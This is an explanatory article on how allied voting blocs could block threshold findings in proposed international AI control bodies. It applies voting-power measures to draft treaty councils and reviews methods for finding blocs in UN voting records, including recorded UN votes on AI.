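# Measuring how allied voting blocs can block international findings on AI thresholds

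## What is voted on, and how voting power is measured

Several proposals for international control of artificial intelligence rely on thresholds that trigger stricter rules once an AI system crosses them. Some thresholds concern capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Others concern the computing power used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps. A threshold finding is a formal decision by the member states of an international body that a system has reached a threshold or that a threshold is set in the wrong place.

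If states decide by vote, the result depends on the voting rule and on which states vote together. Mathematicians and political scientists have studied voting power, a voter's capacity to change the outcome, since the 1940s. A state's share of the votes can be a poor measure of its voting power. On a council of fifteen equal members, the United States and China each have one vote, and neither can block anything alone. But each has allies, and a bloc (a group of states that votes together, by agreement or by habit) may be large enough to block a finding its leader opposes.

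### Whether anyone votes on thresholds yet

As of November 2026, no worldwide body appears to vote on whether AI models have crossed thresholds. The nearest official proposal is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published on 21 September. In it, 22 leaders asked UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. The leaders did not propose a voting rule. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that they also set no thresholds and created no agency. Support has since grown to more than 30 countries, according to Regroup Playbook's newsletter article *Look to the Skies*. The article also lists half a dozen rival proposals from the same General Assembly,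 including a UN convention (Türkiye) and a framework convention (Singapore).

Seven weeks after the call, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which Government.nl has published. They committed to common evaluation methods, incident reporting and early warning, and to exploring whether "a cooperation mechanism would help". The declaration does not set up a voting body.

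Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris text, and neither was an original signatory of the September call. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, rejected centralised international control of AI at the UN Security Council, according to The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*. Washington and Beijing have agreed on a bilateral dialogue and incident channel, though The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* notes that they have no shared definition of an AI incident. The General Assembly has scheduled an informal plenary on AI for 15 December, which Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes as a way to build political support for a further UN dialogue in May 2027.

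The European Union is a partial exception. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission can amend that number, but the amendment takes effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council of member states objects in time. European governments can therefore already vote down a threshold change, but the United States and China have no seat in either body. Only drafts exist for a body that would include them.

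### Three draft rules

The closest of these drafts is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building artificial superintelligence with present methods would lead to human extinction, and the treaty would forbid building it. The drafters offer the text as an illustration and admit that they are not policymakers. The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any post-training run (further training of an existing model) above 10²³ FLOP. The drafters call these numbers best guesses in need of study, so the procedure for changing them is rather important.

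An International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) would administer the treaty. *Article III* sets out its organs, with a note that no such international body exists yet for AI. The relevant one is the Executive Council, which has fifteen seats. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council hold one each, and the other ten go to members elected for two years and spread by region. Each member has one vote, and the permanent members do not have the veto they hold on the Security Council.

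A threshold would change roughly as follows. The Agency tests models trained within the limits, partly to learn whether the limits are still right. Its Technical Secretariat then proposes a new number through the Director-General. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General may put the number into force immediately for thirty days, but it needs the Council's approval to last longer. The Council first seeks consensus. If it has not reached consensus after 24 hours, it votes, and the change stands only if a majority of the members present and voting accept it.

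Suppose the Director-General lowers the training cap from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP after an alarming test. This emergency change lapses after thirty days without approval, so a bloc that wants the old cap back can restore it by blocking approval, without having to propose anything or persuade anyone.

How much this default helps the bloc depends on the voting rule and on attendance. If all fifteen members vote and a simple majority decides, the default makes little difference, because opponents need eight votes either to defeat the confirmation or to repeal a change that is already permanent. Under a two-thirds rule it would matter a great deal, because six refusals would let the change lapse, while a repeal would take ten votes. The Council's quorum is two thirds of its members, which is ten, so on a literal reading six absent states would prevent a valid vote. The drafters include no provision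 for that case.

The Council clearly votes on the compute threshold, but the procedure for capability findings is vaguer. If monitoring of a training run turns up "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", "the ISIA" can order a pause, but the text does not specify which organ acts or whether it votes.

Appointing or recalling the Director-General requires two thirds of the Council, or ten votes. So does granting a carve-out, which is permission to train above the cap for purposes such as medical technology or safety evaluations. Six states can therefore keep the ban intact by refusing a carve-out, whereas eight can loosen it by refusing to confirm a lower cap. Whether blocking power helps or harms safety depends on what happens when the vote fails.

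The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley research group that Yudkowsky founded, published a different draft in November 2025. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) keep the 10²⁴ FLOP cap and the thirty-day emergency rule, but their Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China. The Council acts by consensus, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions, so one member can block a decision without a voting bloc. Scher and colleagues argue that the agreement adapts fastest when few parties have to consent to a change. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft adds that the Council may "perhaps ultimately" consist of the United States and China alone.

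Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes allocating votes in proportion to investment, with 52% for the United States. The project would build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and license outside training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, a threshold it could change over time. Changing the threshold is not on the list of major decisions, which need two thirds of the votes, so it would apparently need only a simple majority, which the United States would hold alone. The United States could also block major decisions alone, but it could not adopt them alone. If necessary, an expert committee rather than the states would decide whether AGI has arrived.

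### The council as a voting game

Of the three, only the first draft would allow blocs to decide outcomes. This section therefore considers a fifteen-member council modeled on that draft, with five permanent and ten elected members. Each member has one vote, and all attend and vote yes or no. The quota, the number of yes votes needed to adopt a decision, is either 8 (the simple majority for confirming a threshold change) or 10 (the two-thirds majority for carve-outs, which another treaty might well require for threshold findings too).

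Moshé Machover's 2007 discussion note, *Voting power when voters' independence is not assumed*, sets out the standard vocabulary. A division splits the voters into a yes camp and a no camp. With n voters there are 2ⁿ possible divisions, so fifteen states can divide in 32,768 ways. A simple voting game is a rule that assigns adoption or failure to every division, such that changing a vote from no to yes never turns adoption into failure.

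A winning coalition is a set of voters large enough to reach the quota by itself. A blocking coalition is a set large enough to stop a decision if all its members refuse to support it. When n members have equal votes and the quota is q, blocking takes n − q + 1 members. With 15 members, that is eight at a quota of 8 and six at a quota of 10.

A voter is critical if its vote would change the outcome, given how the others have voted. On this council that happens when exactly q − 1 of the other fourteen have voted yes, because the finding is then one vote short. The three classic measures all count these situations, but they differ in what they divide the count by or how they weight it.

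**The Penrose–Banzhaf measure** is the probability that a voter is critical when all divisions are equally likely. Lionel Penrose proposed it in 1946, and John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, independently developed the same measure in the 1960s.

Penrose–Banzhaf measure of voter i = (divisions of the other voters in which i is critical) ÷ 2ⁿ⁻¹

At a quota of 8, a member is critical when exactly seven of the other fourteen vote yes. This happens in 3,432 of the 2¹⁴ = 16,384 ways those fourteen can divide, so the measure is 3432/16384 = 0.209. At a quota of 10, exactly nine of the others must vote yes, which can happen in 2,002 ways, and the measure drops to 2002/16384 = 0.122.

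Penrose also proved that the measure equals twice the probability of being on the winning side, minus one. A member of the council therefore gets the outcome it voted for about 60% of the time at quota 8 and 56% of the time at quota 10. A state whose vote had no effect would get the outcome it voted for 50% of the time by chance.

**The Shapley–Shubik index**, which Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published in 1954, is based on every order in which the states could join the yes camp one at a time. In each order, the state that turns the losing coalition into a winning one is the pivot. A state's index is the share of all n! orders in which it is the pivot, where n is the number of states.

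Shapley–Shubik index of voter i = Σ s!(n − s − 1)! ÷ n!

The sum runs over every coalition that loses without i and wins with i, and s is the number of members in that coalition before i joins. For the council at quota 10, there are 2,002 such coalitions of nine states, each with weight 9! × 5!/15!, and the total is exactly 1/15. The total is also 1/15 at quota 8, because the pivot is whichever member joins eighth, or tenth at quota 10, and each of the fifteen equal members is equally likely to join in that place. The values always add up to 1 across the voters, so the index measures how power is shared among them, but not how much harder a higher quota makes action for everybody.

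**Coleman's power to prevent action** is the measure closest to the question of blocking. The sociologist James Coleman introduced it in 1971. It counts only the divisions in which the decision passes, and gives the share of them in which a given voter could have stopped it by switching to no.

Power of voter i to prevent action = (winning coalitions in which i is critical) ÷ (all winning coalitions)

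With a quota of 10, a coalition wins if it has ten or more members, which gives 3,003 + 1,365 + 455 + 105 + 15 + 1 = 4,944 winning coalitions. Each state is critical in 2,002 of them, so its power to prevent action is 2,002/4,944 = 0.405. With a quota of 8, exactly half of all coalitions (16,384) win, and a state's power to prevent action equals its Penrose–Banzhaf measure, 0.209.

| Fifteen equal members, no blocs | Quota 8 | Quota 10 |
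|---|---|---|
| Members needed to block | 8 | 6 |
| Probability that a finding passes | 0.500 | 0.151 |
| Penrose–Banzhaf measure | 0.209 | 0.122 |
| Shapley–Shubik index | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| Coleman's power to prevent action | 0.209 | 0.405 |

Raising the quota from 8 to 10 cuts the Penrose–Banzhaf measure by two fifths, leaves another measure unchanged and nearly doubles Coleman's measure of the power to block. The Penrose–Banzhaf measure falls because, if every state votes by coin toss, a finding that needs ten votes fails 85% of the time, mostly by enough that no single vote would have changed the result. Coleman's blocking measure rises because the findings that do pass tend to pass narrowly. Of the 4,944 winning coalitions, 3,003 have exactly ten members, and any one of those ten could have defeated the finding by changing its vote. Coleman's companion measure, of the power to turn a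 failure into an adoption, falls from 0.209 to 0.072. Treaty designers who raise the quota to make findings more authoritative also give every reluctant member a better chance of stopping one.

The two other drafts are useful checks on the formulas. With two members and a consensus rule, as in the MIRI draft, each state has a Penrose–Banzhaf measure of 0.5, because half the time the other state refuses and its own vote makes no difference. Its power to prevent action is 1, as it should be for a veto. Under a simple majority in Forethought's scheme, the United States is critical in every division and has a measure of 1, while all the other shareholders have 0. They hold up to 48% of the votes but can affect the outcome only if the rule requires more than a majority.

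### What the equal figures leave out

Every number in the table measures a priori voting power, which depends only on the voting rule and ignores what the voters want. In Machover's note, this means assuming that each voter is as likely to vote yes as no and votes independently of the others. These assumptions make all 32,768 possible divisions of the voters equally likely. An analyst may make them because they have no information about the states and the proposals, or may deliberately set such information aside.

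A posteriori voting power is calculated from past votes instead of coin tosses. The analyst counts how the same voters divided on enough past occasions and uses those counts to estimate the probability of each division. If two states have voted alike for decades, divisions in which they vote differently get little weight.

Actual voting power, the third notion in the note, is based on voters' preferences. Several theorists give each voter an ideal point, its preferred position in a space of one or more political dimensions, and place the proposal and the status quo in the same space. They assess a voter's power by how far a small shift in its preferences would move the outcome.

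There is a decent case for using the a priori figures when writing a voting rule, because the rule may well outlast today's alliances. A drafter who sets the quota to fit those alliances could regret it. The draft ISIA treaty has no expiry date, and a fundamental change to its voting procedures would need an amendment that no party rejects. Half the elected seats on the Council come up for election every year.

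The equal figures are misleading, however, as a guide to whether a particular finding will be adopted. The a priori assumptions imply that six named states all vote the same way only once in 32 votes, which is implausible for six close allies. Suppose one state on the council is certain to vote no, while the other fourteen are each independently equally likely to vote yes or no. At quota 10, its opposition lowers the chance of adoption from 15% to 9%. If five allies always copy its vote, the chance is zero, because six no votes are a blocking coalition. At quota 8, the lone opponent lowers the chance from 50% to 40%. With the same five followers it falls to 2%, because eight of the remaining nine states would have to vote yes. The a priori measure for that state is the same with or without followers, 0.122 at quota 10 and 0.209 at quota 8.

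The obvious fix is to replace the coin tosses with real voting patterns, although Machover doubts that the probability of being critical still measures influence once votes are correlated. This fix also requires data on which states would vote together. A hypothetical AI council has no voting record, so the data has to come from the same states' votes elsewhere.

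## Finding the blocs in United Nations voting records

Most analysts use voting data from the United Nations General Assembly, where all 193 member states have one vote each and take positions on dozens of resolutions a year. The Security Council provides less data, although its size makes it seem a closer match for a fifteen-member council. Most states have no seat on it, and it held only 54 votes in 2024 and adopted 30 resolutions unanimously, according to the US State Department's *Report to Congress on Voting Practices in the United Nations for 2024*.

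To identify bloc members from the Assembly's votes, an analyst has to measure how similarly each pair of states votes, then decide how similar their votes must be for them to count as allies. Several measures exist, and they can give quite different results for the same pair.

### Agreement and the S-score

The simplest measure is raw agreement.

Agreement = (votes on which both states voted the same way) ÷ (votes in which both took part)

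Raw agreement counts any two different votes as full disagreement. If the United States votes no and Japan abstains, the pair scores the same as if Japan had voted yes, although Japan may have abstained to avoid opposing Washington.

In 1999 the political scientists Curtis Signorino and Jeffrey Ritter proposed the S-score, which gives two states partial credit for agreement when only one of them abstains. It became the standard measure in international relations research. The analyst codes each vote as 1 for no, 2 for abstain and 3 for yes, then adds up the distances between the two states' votes.

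S = 1 − 2 × (sum of distances) ÷ (largest possible sum)

S runs from −1, for two states that oppose each other on every vote, to 1, for two states that always vote alike. Suppose two states vote on ten resolutions. They cast the same yes or no vote on seven, one of them abstains on two, and they oppose each other on one. The distances add up to 4 out of a possible 20, so S is 0.6. But the result depends on what the analyst does with the two abstentions:

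| Treatment of abstentions (same ten votes) | Agreement | S |
|---|---|---|
| No partial credit | 70% | 0.40 |
| Halfway between yes and no | 80% | 0.60 |
| Halfway, with squared distances | 85% | 0.70 |
| Votes with an abstention dropped | 87.5% | 0.75 |

Dropping every vote in which either state abstained is the hardest choice to defend. Häge (2011) points out in *Choice or Circumstance?* that this discards a lot of information. He squares the distances, so a yes–no split weighs four times as much as a split between an abstention and a no. In later work, he and Simon Hug returned to unsquared distances because they saw no compelling reason for the factor of four.

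None of these treatments quite fits blocking. If a finding needs a fixed number of yes votes, an abstention counts against it as much as a no vote does. An ally that abstains whenever the United States votes no would therefore help block the finding as much as one that votes no, but S gives it only half credit.

Häge objects mainly to the zero point of S, which treats two states as neutral towards each other when their disagreement is half the possible maximum, however those states usually behave. He illustrates the problem with military alliances, the other common source of data for S. Most pairs of states have no alliance, so any two states have many non-allies in common, and S counts each one as agreement. With these data, S rates the United Kingdom as closer to China than to the United States throughout the Cold War.

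Blocs are hard to identify in the General Assembly because most members vote yes on most resolutions, so even two governments with little in common will usually agree. In 2024, the average member voted against only 8% of the resolutions put to a vote, and abstentions made up 12% of all recorded votes.

### Correcting for chance

Häge's remedy is to compare the disagreement between two states with the disagreement expected if each kept its usual voting habits but voted independently of the other.

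Corrected agreement = 1 − (observed disagreement) ÷ (disagreement expected by chance)

Suppose two states each vote yes on 90% of resolutions and no on the rest. If they voted independently, both would vote yes on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of resolutions and both would vote no on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would agree on 82% by chance and disagree on 18%. If they actually agree on 85%, they disagree on 15%, and the corrected score is 1 − 0.15/0.18 = 0.17. Their S score is 0.70. An analyst using S would probably call them close allies, but the corrected score shows that they agree only slightly more than they would by chance.

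The correction has two common versions. Cohen's κ (kappa) calculates chance disagreement from each state's own voting habits, as in the example, while Scott's π (pi) first averages the two states' habits. The results are identical when both states vote yes equally often, but they can differ when one state objects far more often than the other.

Suppose one state votes yes 40% of the time and another 90%, and the first votes no whenever the second does. They disagree on half of the votes. Under κ, chance disagreement is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 58%, which gives a score of 0.14 and makes them mild allies. Under π, the average yes rate is 65%, so chance disagreement is 2 × 0.65 × 0.35 = 45.5%, which gives a score of −0.10 and makes them mild opponents.

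The United States, an extreme case of a frequent objector, voted against 54% of the resolutions put to a vote in 2024. Häge prefers π for UN votes. Forming an alliance takes substantial resources, so a state may have few allies simply because it is weak, but voting no in the Assembly is about as easy as voting yes. If one state votes no much more often than another, that probably reflects a real difference in policy, which κ would discount.

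The choice of measure can change research findings. Häge reran a 2007 study by Erik Gartzke on the causes of war. States with similar foreign policies appeared more likely to go to war with each other when the model used S, but the effect was no longer statistically significant when it used π or κ.

However, the two states with a corrected score of 0.17 still vote together 85% of the time and would presumably continue to on a similar agenda, so the score isn't a forecast of how often they will agree. The correction helps to show whether they have anything in common beyond a habit of voting yes, which matters more if a threshold finding is the kind of proposal that divides states. Häge's *Chance-Corrected Measures of Foreign Policy Similarity (FPSIM Version 2) Data* provides ready-made scores for S, κ and π, but its UN series ends in 2015, so an analyst who wants to list today's blocs has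 to calculate the scores from the votes.

### Voting coincidence with the United States

The State Department has reported to Congress since the 1980s on how often other countries vote with the United States. Its current measure, voting coincidence, gives a country one point each time it votes the same way as the United States, half a point when only one of the two abstains, and nothing for an opposite vote, then divides the total by the number of votes.

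Apart from absences, S equals twice the coincidence score minus one, so the coincidence score shares S's weakness of making no allowance for agreement by chance. The average member scored 46% in 2024. Israel scored highest at 89% and Nicaragua lowest at 21%, while Germany, France, Albania, Ukraine and Australia tied at 72%.

Absences add a problem of their own. The State Department scores them as half a point, on the reasoning that a government may stay away on purpose. But Venezuela and Afghanistan missed every vote in 2024 because they owed the UN money and had lost the right to vote. Half a point per absence would give each of them 50%, which is above the average and tells us nothing about their views. (The department's method section also contains a sentence that excludes absences from the calculation, so anyone reusing the figures should check which rule it applied.)

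A low score doesn't put a country in China's bloc either, so an analyst has to measure closeness to China separately. Even Russia, China's best-known partner, voted with China in the Assembly only about 67% of the time in 2024, down from about 77% in 2018 (Andersson, *Friends Moving Apart?*).

### Ideal points

All the measures so far compare two states at a time. The main alternative places every state on a common scale. In *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data*, Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten (2017) estimated an ideal point for each state in each year from 1946 to 2012. They placed these points on a single dimension, which they interpret as a state's position towards the US-led liberal order.

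They use an ordinal spatial model, which treats no, abstain and yes as ordered steps. In the usual form of such a model, each state has an underlying level of support for each resolution.

Support of state i for resolution v = (βᵥ × θᵢ) + random noise

Here θᵢ is the state's ideal point, and βᵥ describes how sharply the resolution divides states along the scale and in which direction. Each resolution also has two cut points. A state votes no if its support is below the lower one, abstains if it is between them, and votes yes if it is above the upper one. A computer searches for the values of θ, β and the cut points that best fit all the votes.

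For example, if β is 1, the cut points are −0.5 and 0.5, and the noise is standard normal, then a state at θ = 1 has a 69% chance of voting yes, a 24% chance of abstaining and a 7% chance of voting no. For a state at θ = −1, the chances of yes and no are swapped.

This approach can separate a change in a state's position from a change in the Assembly's agenda. Suppose two states always disagree about one conflict and always agree on everything else. If the Assembly votes on that conflict 10 times out of 50 this year and 25 times out of 50 next year, their raw agreement drops from 80% to 50% without either government changing its mind. Bailey and colleagues handle this by using resolutions that come back in nearly the same words. These resolutions link one year to another, because a state that votes differently on the same text has probably changed its position.

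Häge and Hug (2016), in *Consensus Decisions and Similarity Measures in International Organizations*, object that the bridges rest on very strong assumptions. The model must assume that one dimension is enough, that this dimension means the same thing every year, and that ideal points always translate into votes on the repeated resolutions in the same way. They cite Jessee and also Lewis and Tausanovitch, who examined similar methods in studies of the US Congress and found that the necessary assumptions almost never held.

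The single dimension is a particular worry for AI because states might divide over compute limits by whether they have an AI industry, which needn't match their views on the liberal order. *A two-dimensional analysis of seventy years of United Nations voting* (Bailey and Voeten, 2018) later examined a second dimension. Political scientists can also calculate voting power directly from ideal points, but to list a bloc's members they need only the distances between those points and a cut-off.

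S and ideal points share one more gap. Gallop and Minhas argue in *A network approach to measuring state preferences* that both discount higher-order effects, which are patterns that involve more than two states at once. A blocking coalition is such a pattern. A leader might have five allies that each agree with it on 90% of yes-or-no votes. If the allies all break away on the same resolutions, the six states vote as one 90% of the time. If each breaks away on different resolutions, they do so only 50% of the time. The leader's five pairwise scores are the same in both cases, but the difference matters a great deal at a quota of 10, where six refusals block a finding.

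### Which votes are in the sample

Every measure also depends on what the Assembly happened to vote on. It adopted 342 resolutions in 2024 but voted on only 95 of them, and the other 247 passed by consensus.

Häge and Hug think it is a mistake to leave out consensus decisions. They would count each one as a yes from every state, since every state had the chance to object and didn't. By their count, the share of resolutions that went to a roll call has varied from about 10% to almost 50% since 1945, and this alone can distort comparisons over time. In their constructed example, the United States and the Soviet Union disagree on four of the same ten resolutions in each of two years, and neither changes its position on any of them. Two of the ten are consensus decisions in the first year and four are in the second, because other states have come to agree. The disagreement between the superpowers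 is 40% in both years if consensus decisions are included, but appears to rise from 50% to 67% if they are left out.

Counting consensus decisions as agreement makes governments look more alike. Including all 247 from 2024 raises Nicaragua's coincidence with the United States from 21% to about 78%, and Israel's from 89% to about 97%. A government may also have joined a consensus under pressure. Häge and Hug accept this, but reply that the same is true of recorded yes votes.

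The Executive Council in the draft ISIA treaty would vote only after consensus had failed. For a threshold council like this, a record of what states do when consensus fails is more useful than a comparison of how friendly they are overall. That is a decent reason to use roll calls alone, provided that nobody presents the result as a measure of how states get along in general.

Recurring subjects also distort the results. Resolutions related to Israel made up about 16% of those put to a vote in 2024, or roughly 15 out of 95. A state that opposed the United States on all 15 but agreed with it on 60 of the other 80 would have an agreement rate of 63%. Without the Israel votes, the rate would be 75%. With a cut-off of 70%, the state's place in the US bloc would therefore depend on whether those votes were counted, even though their subject has little to do with AI.

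Votes on single paragraphs can have a similar effect. States sometimes vote on up to a dozen paragraphs before voting on the whole resolution, so one controversial resolution could appear in the data thirteen times. The State Department used to include these votes in its score but now leaves them out because they distorted it. An analyst who downloads raw voting data should check for paragraph votes.

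### Who moved in 2025?

Two readings of the same UN votes conflicted in early 2026. The research company Focaldata uses a weighted correlation of votes to place each country on an axis from −1 (the United States) to +1 (China). It labels countries below −0.3 as US-aligned, those above 0.3 as China-aligned and the rest as neutral. Focaldata's *Mapping the new geopolitical axis* concluded that the geopolitical centre of gravity was moving towards China, "driven mainly by Europe's increased distance from the US". Semafor repeated the claim in its headline, *Global powers pivot toward China, report shows* (2026).

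Erik Voeten, who maintains the ideal-point data, disagreed. In Good Authority's *The world isn’t moving away from the U.S* (2026), he concluded that the United States had moved away from the world while its allies had mostly stayed where they were. He compared how each country voted on resolutions that came up again in 2025. The United States switched its vote on 12 of them, more than in any earlier year, compared with 4 in 2018 and 3 in 2019. The main US allies were among the 104 countries that did not switch, and most others switched once or twice. Argentina was the other country with a large shift.

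A score of closeness to the United States measures only the gap between two states, so it can't show which of them changed its votes. Germany's voting coincidence with the United States was 72% in 2024. If the Assembly had repeated the same 95 votes a year later, and the United States had reversed itself on 12 of those on which the two had agreed, Germany's score would have fallen to about 59%. It would have fallen by the same amount if Germany had reversed itself on those 12 votes instead.

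Focaldata's axis is another problem, because any country that moves away from the American end must move toward the Chinese end. Separate scores for agreement with each power would at least show whether a country had left one bloc without joining the other.

Voeten's evidence is stronger on who changed their votes, since he looked at each country's own record. But votes on repeated resolutions can't show whether a government has changed course only on new subjects, such as AI. Still, it would be odd for 104 countries to realign towards China without changing any of their votes on old subjects.

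The dispute can change which countries are listed as bloc members. Suppose that the United States and five other council members fall on the American side of the −0.3 cut-off, one of them narrowly, at −0.32. Together they can block a finding at a quota of 10. If American vote-switching moves that country to −0.28, the listed bloc shrinks to five and is too small to block, although the country's own votes haven't changed. The smaller bloc may be the right forecast, because an ally that didn't follow the United States in 2025 might not follow it on an AI finding.

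But the implications depend on who moved. If the United States moved, China's bloc has gained no members, and a later administration could reunite the old US bloc by moving back. The Biden administration set some precedent by reversing five of the seven switches from Trump's first term. If the allies moved instead, neither conclusion about the blocs holds.

### Blocs change with the subject

Looking at one subject at a time reduces some of these problems. In *Behind the Ballots and the Bluster*, Wessel and Deen (2026) of the Clingendael Institute, a Dutch think tank, examined eleven Assembly resolutions on the war in Ukraine that Ukraine and its partners put forward between March 2022 and December 2025. Over that period, yes votes fell from 141 to 79 and abstentions rose from 35 to 73.

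Wessel and Deen then sorted countries into nine groups based on how they voted and what the resolutions said. One group always voted with Ukraine. Another did so except when a resolution made an especially contentious demand, such as reparations or Russia's suspension from the Human Rights Council. Two groups showed declining support, and two consisted of countries that normally abstained or stayed away. Six African states had moved from abstaining towards voting no. Belarus, North Korea, Eritrea, Nicaragua and Mali almost always voted with Russia. Syria did not fit any group because its position changed after the fall of the Assad government.

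A diplomat can learn much more from this than from an average, because it separates fixed positions from movable ones. It also requires the researchers to make many judgements, including which resolutions count as contentious.

The ninth group, which Wessel and Deen call "US followers", is the most relevant to blocs and has the weakest basis. It consists of countries that had supported Ukraine until February 2025 and then abstained or voted no on one resolution, which the United States opposed after a quarrel between Presidents Trump and Zelensky. Israel, Hungary, the Marshall Islands and Palau joined the United States in voting no, and many more abstained. Wessel and Deen suggest that these countries may have followed the United States or may not have wanted to choose between it and Ukraine, but one vote isn't enough to tell which.

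A general list of countries that vote with the United States can be badly wrong on a particular subject. Canada was among the eight countries with the highest US voting coincidence in 2024, but it belongs to the group that always voted with Ukraine, so it opposed the United States on that resolution. Japan, South Korea and New Zealand did the same. The bloc is different again on Gaza. In June 2025, 149 states supported a resolution and only 12 voted against it, 7 of them Pacific Island states, according to the Parliament of Australia's *UN voting patterns reflect the changing geopolitical landscape*.

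Another approach is to select votes by who opposed whom. The Elcano Royal Institute's *The US-China rivalry and Latin American geopolitics* uses resolutions on which the United States and China took opposite sides, including 11 on human rights and 12 on trade and development. This approach suits a council on which the two powers lead rival blocs. It would not help with a finding that both want to block, as they might well if a lower compute cap would bind both countries' companies.

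### What to record with a list of members

Since so much depends on these decisions, a list of bloc members should come with a note of how the analyst made it. At a minimum, the note should cover:

- The period. A list from 2024 and a list from 2025 may differ mainly because the United States changed its votes. A count of each state's switches on repeated resolutions will help to show whether that happened.
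- The subjects, including whether the sample contains consensus decisions, paragraph votes and the annual resolutions on Israel. Roll calls on AI are the closest match for a threshold finding, with arms control perhaps the next best.
- The treatment of abstentions and absences. If the list is for estimating blocking power under a fixed quota, it makes sense to run the numbers once with abstentions counted as refusals.
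- The measure and its cut-off. Focaldata's 0.3 and a coincidence of 70% are both conventions, and neither marks a natural break between allies and everyone else.
- The result with another cut-off. If the US bloc on a fifteen-member council has six members at 0.3 but four at 0.4, it can block a two-thirds decision under one convention and not under the other, and the analyst should report both.

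## How states have voted on artificial intelligence

Since November 2023, the UN General Assembly and its committees have held several recorded votes on AI. These votes are probably the best guide to which states would vote together on a threshold finding, although none concerned a particular model. The table lists the main votes, with the positions of the Security Council's five permanent members.

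All 193 member states sit on each of the Assembly's main committees, so they usually vote on a draft twice, first in committee and then in plenary a few weeks later. The First Committee handles disarmament and the Second handles economic and development questions.

| Vote | Yes–no–abstain | US | China | Russia | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, First Committee, Nov 2023 | 164–5–8 | yes | abstain | no | (yes) | (yes) |
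| Military AI, First Committee, Nov 2024 | 165–2–6 | (yes) | (yes) | no | (yes) | (yes) |
| Autonomous weapons, Assembly, Dec 2025 | 164–6–7 | no | abstain | no | (yes) | (yes) |
| Military AI, Assembly, Dec 2025 | 167–5–5 | no | (yes) | no | (yes) | (yes) |
| AI in nuclear command, Assembly, Dec 2025 | 118–9–44 | no | not a no | no | no | no |
| Scientific panel, Assembly, Feb 2026 | 117–2–2 | no | (yes) | (yes) | (yes) | (yes) |
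| Russia's AI resolution, Second Committee, Nov 2026 | 79–57–42 | (no) | yes | yes | (no) | (no) |

Brackets mark inferences. The UN's meeting summaries usually list only the states that voted no or abstained, so "(yes)" means that a state is on neither list and either voted yes or didn't vote. For the vote on nuclear command, the summary lists the nine opponents but not the 44 abstainers, so China's position is unclear.

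The last row has the weakest source. Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026) relays the tally from TASS, the Russian state news agency, and names six of the supporters, including China. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* quotes Dmitry Chumakov, a Russian deputy ambassador to the UN, who describes the opponents only as Western states. A UN roll call does not seem to be public yet, so "(no)" is a guess based on his description. The Assembly will probably take up the text in plenary in December.

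This autumn's First Committee vote on autonomous weapons seems to have gone much like the earlier ones. The resolution received 163 yes votes, according to the headline of Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, up from 156 in committee a year earlier.

### Who votes with the United States

The United States has changed sides on military AI. In 2023, its delegate told the First Committee that it supported the resolution on autonomous weapons but would not support any process that competed with an expert group in Geneva, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. The United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* names all the states that opposed the 2024 resolution on military AI or abstained on it, and the United States is not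 among them. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) records that by December 2025 the United States was voting against the successors to both resolutions.

The US switch is a rough test of which states follow Washington. In 2024, only North Korea and Russia opposed the military AI resolution. In 2025, Burundi, Israel and the United States joined them, and Argentina abstained. At most three other states therefore moved in the same direction as the United States, while 167 states voted yes. Those three may have had their own reasons, and the resolutions differed, since the first asked states for their views and the second set up informal exchanges in Geneva. Still, the result fits Voeten's conclusion that the United States moved in 2025 and its allies mostly stayed where they were.

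States also voted on single paragraphs of the 2025 text, and the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) gives the full roll calls. The committee held separate votes on seven operative paragraphs, the part of a resolution that sets out what should happen. The United States voted for one and against six:

- On two of the six it was alone.
- On two, Iran and Russia joined it.
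- On one, Argentina and Russia joined it.
- On one, Argentina, Israel and Russia joined it.

Israel had the highest voting coincidence with the United States in 2024, but it joined the United States in voting no on only one of the six paragraphs. It abstained on four and voted yes on one.

The pattern changes if abstentions count as refusals, as they would on a council that required a fixed number of yes votes. Israel and Argentina each withheld a yes vote on five of the six paragraphs, while Russia, Iran, Belarus, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia withheld theirs on all six. An analyst would be unlikely to count those five as an American bloc, but on such a council they would have been more useful to Washington than Israel.

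Even fewer states sided with the United States in the vote on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts are to summarise research on the technology's risks and benefits in an annual report. In February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the experts' appointment and called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Its delegate argued that the UN should keep to its core missions and not try to regulate or stifle a technology that will decide economic and strategic competition.

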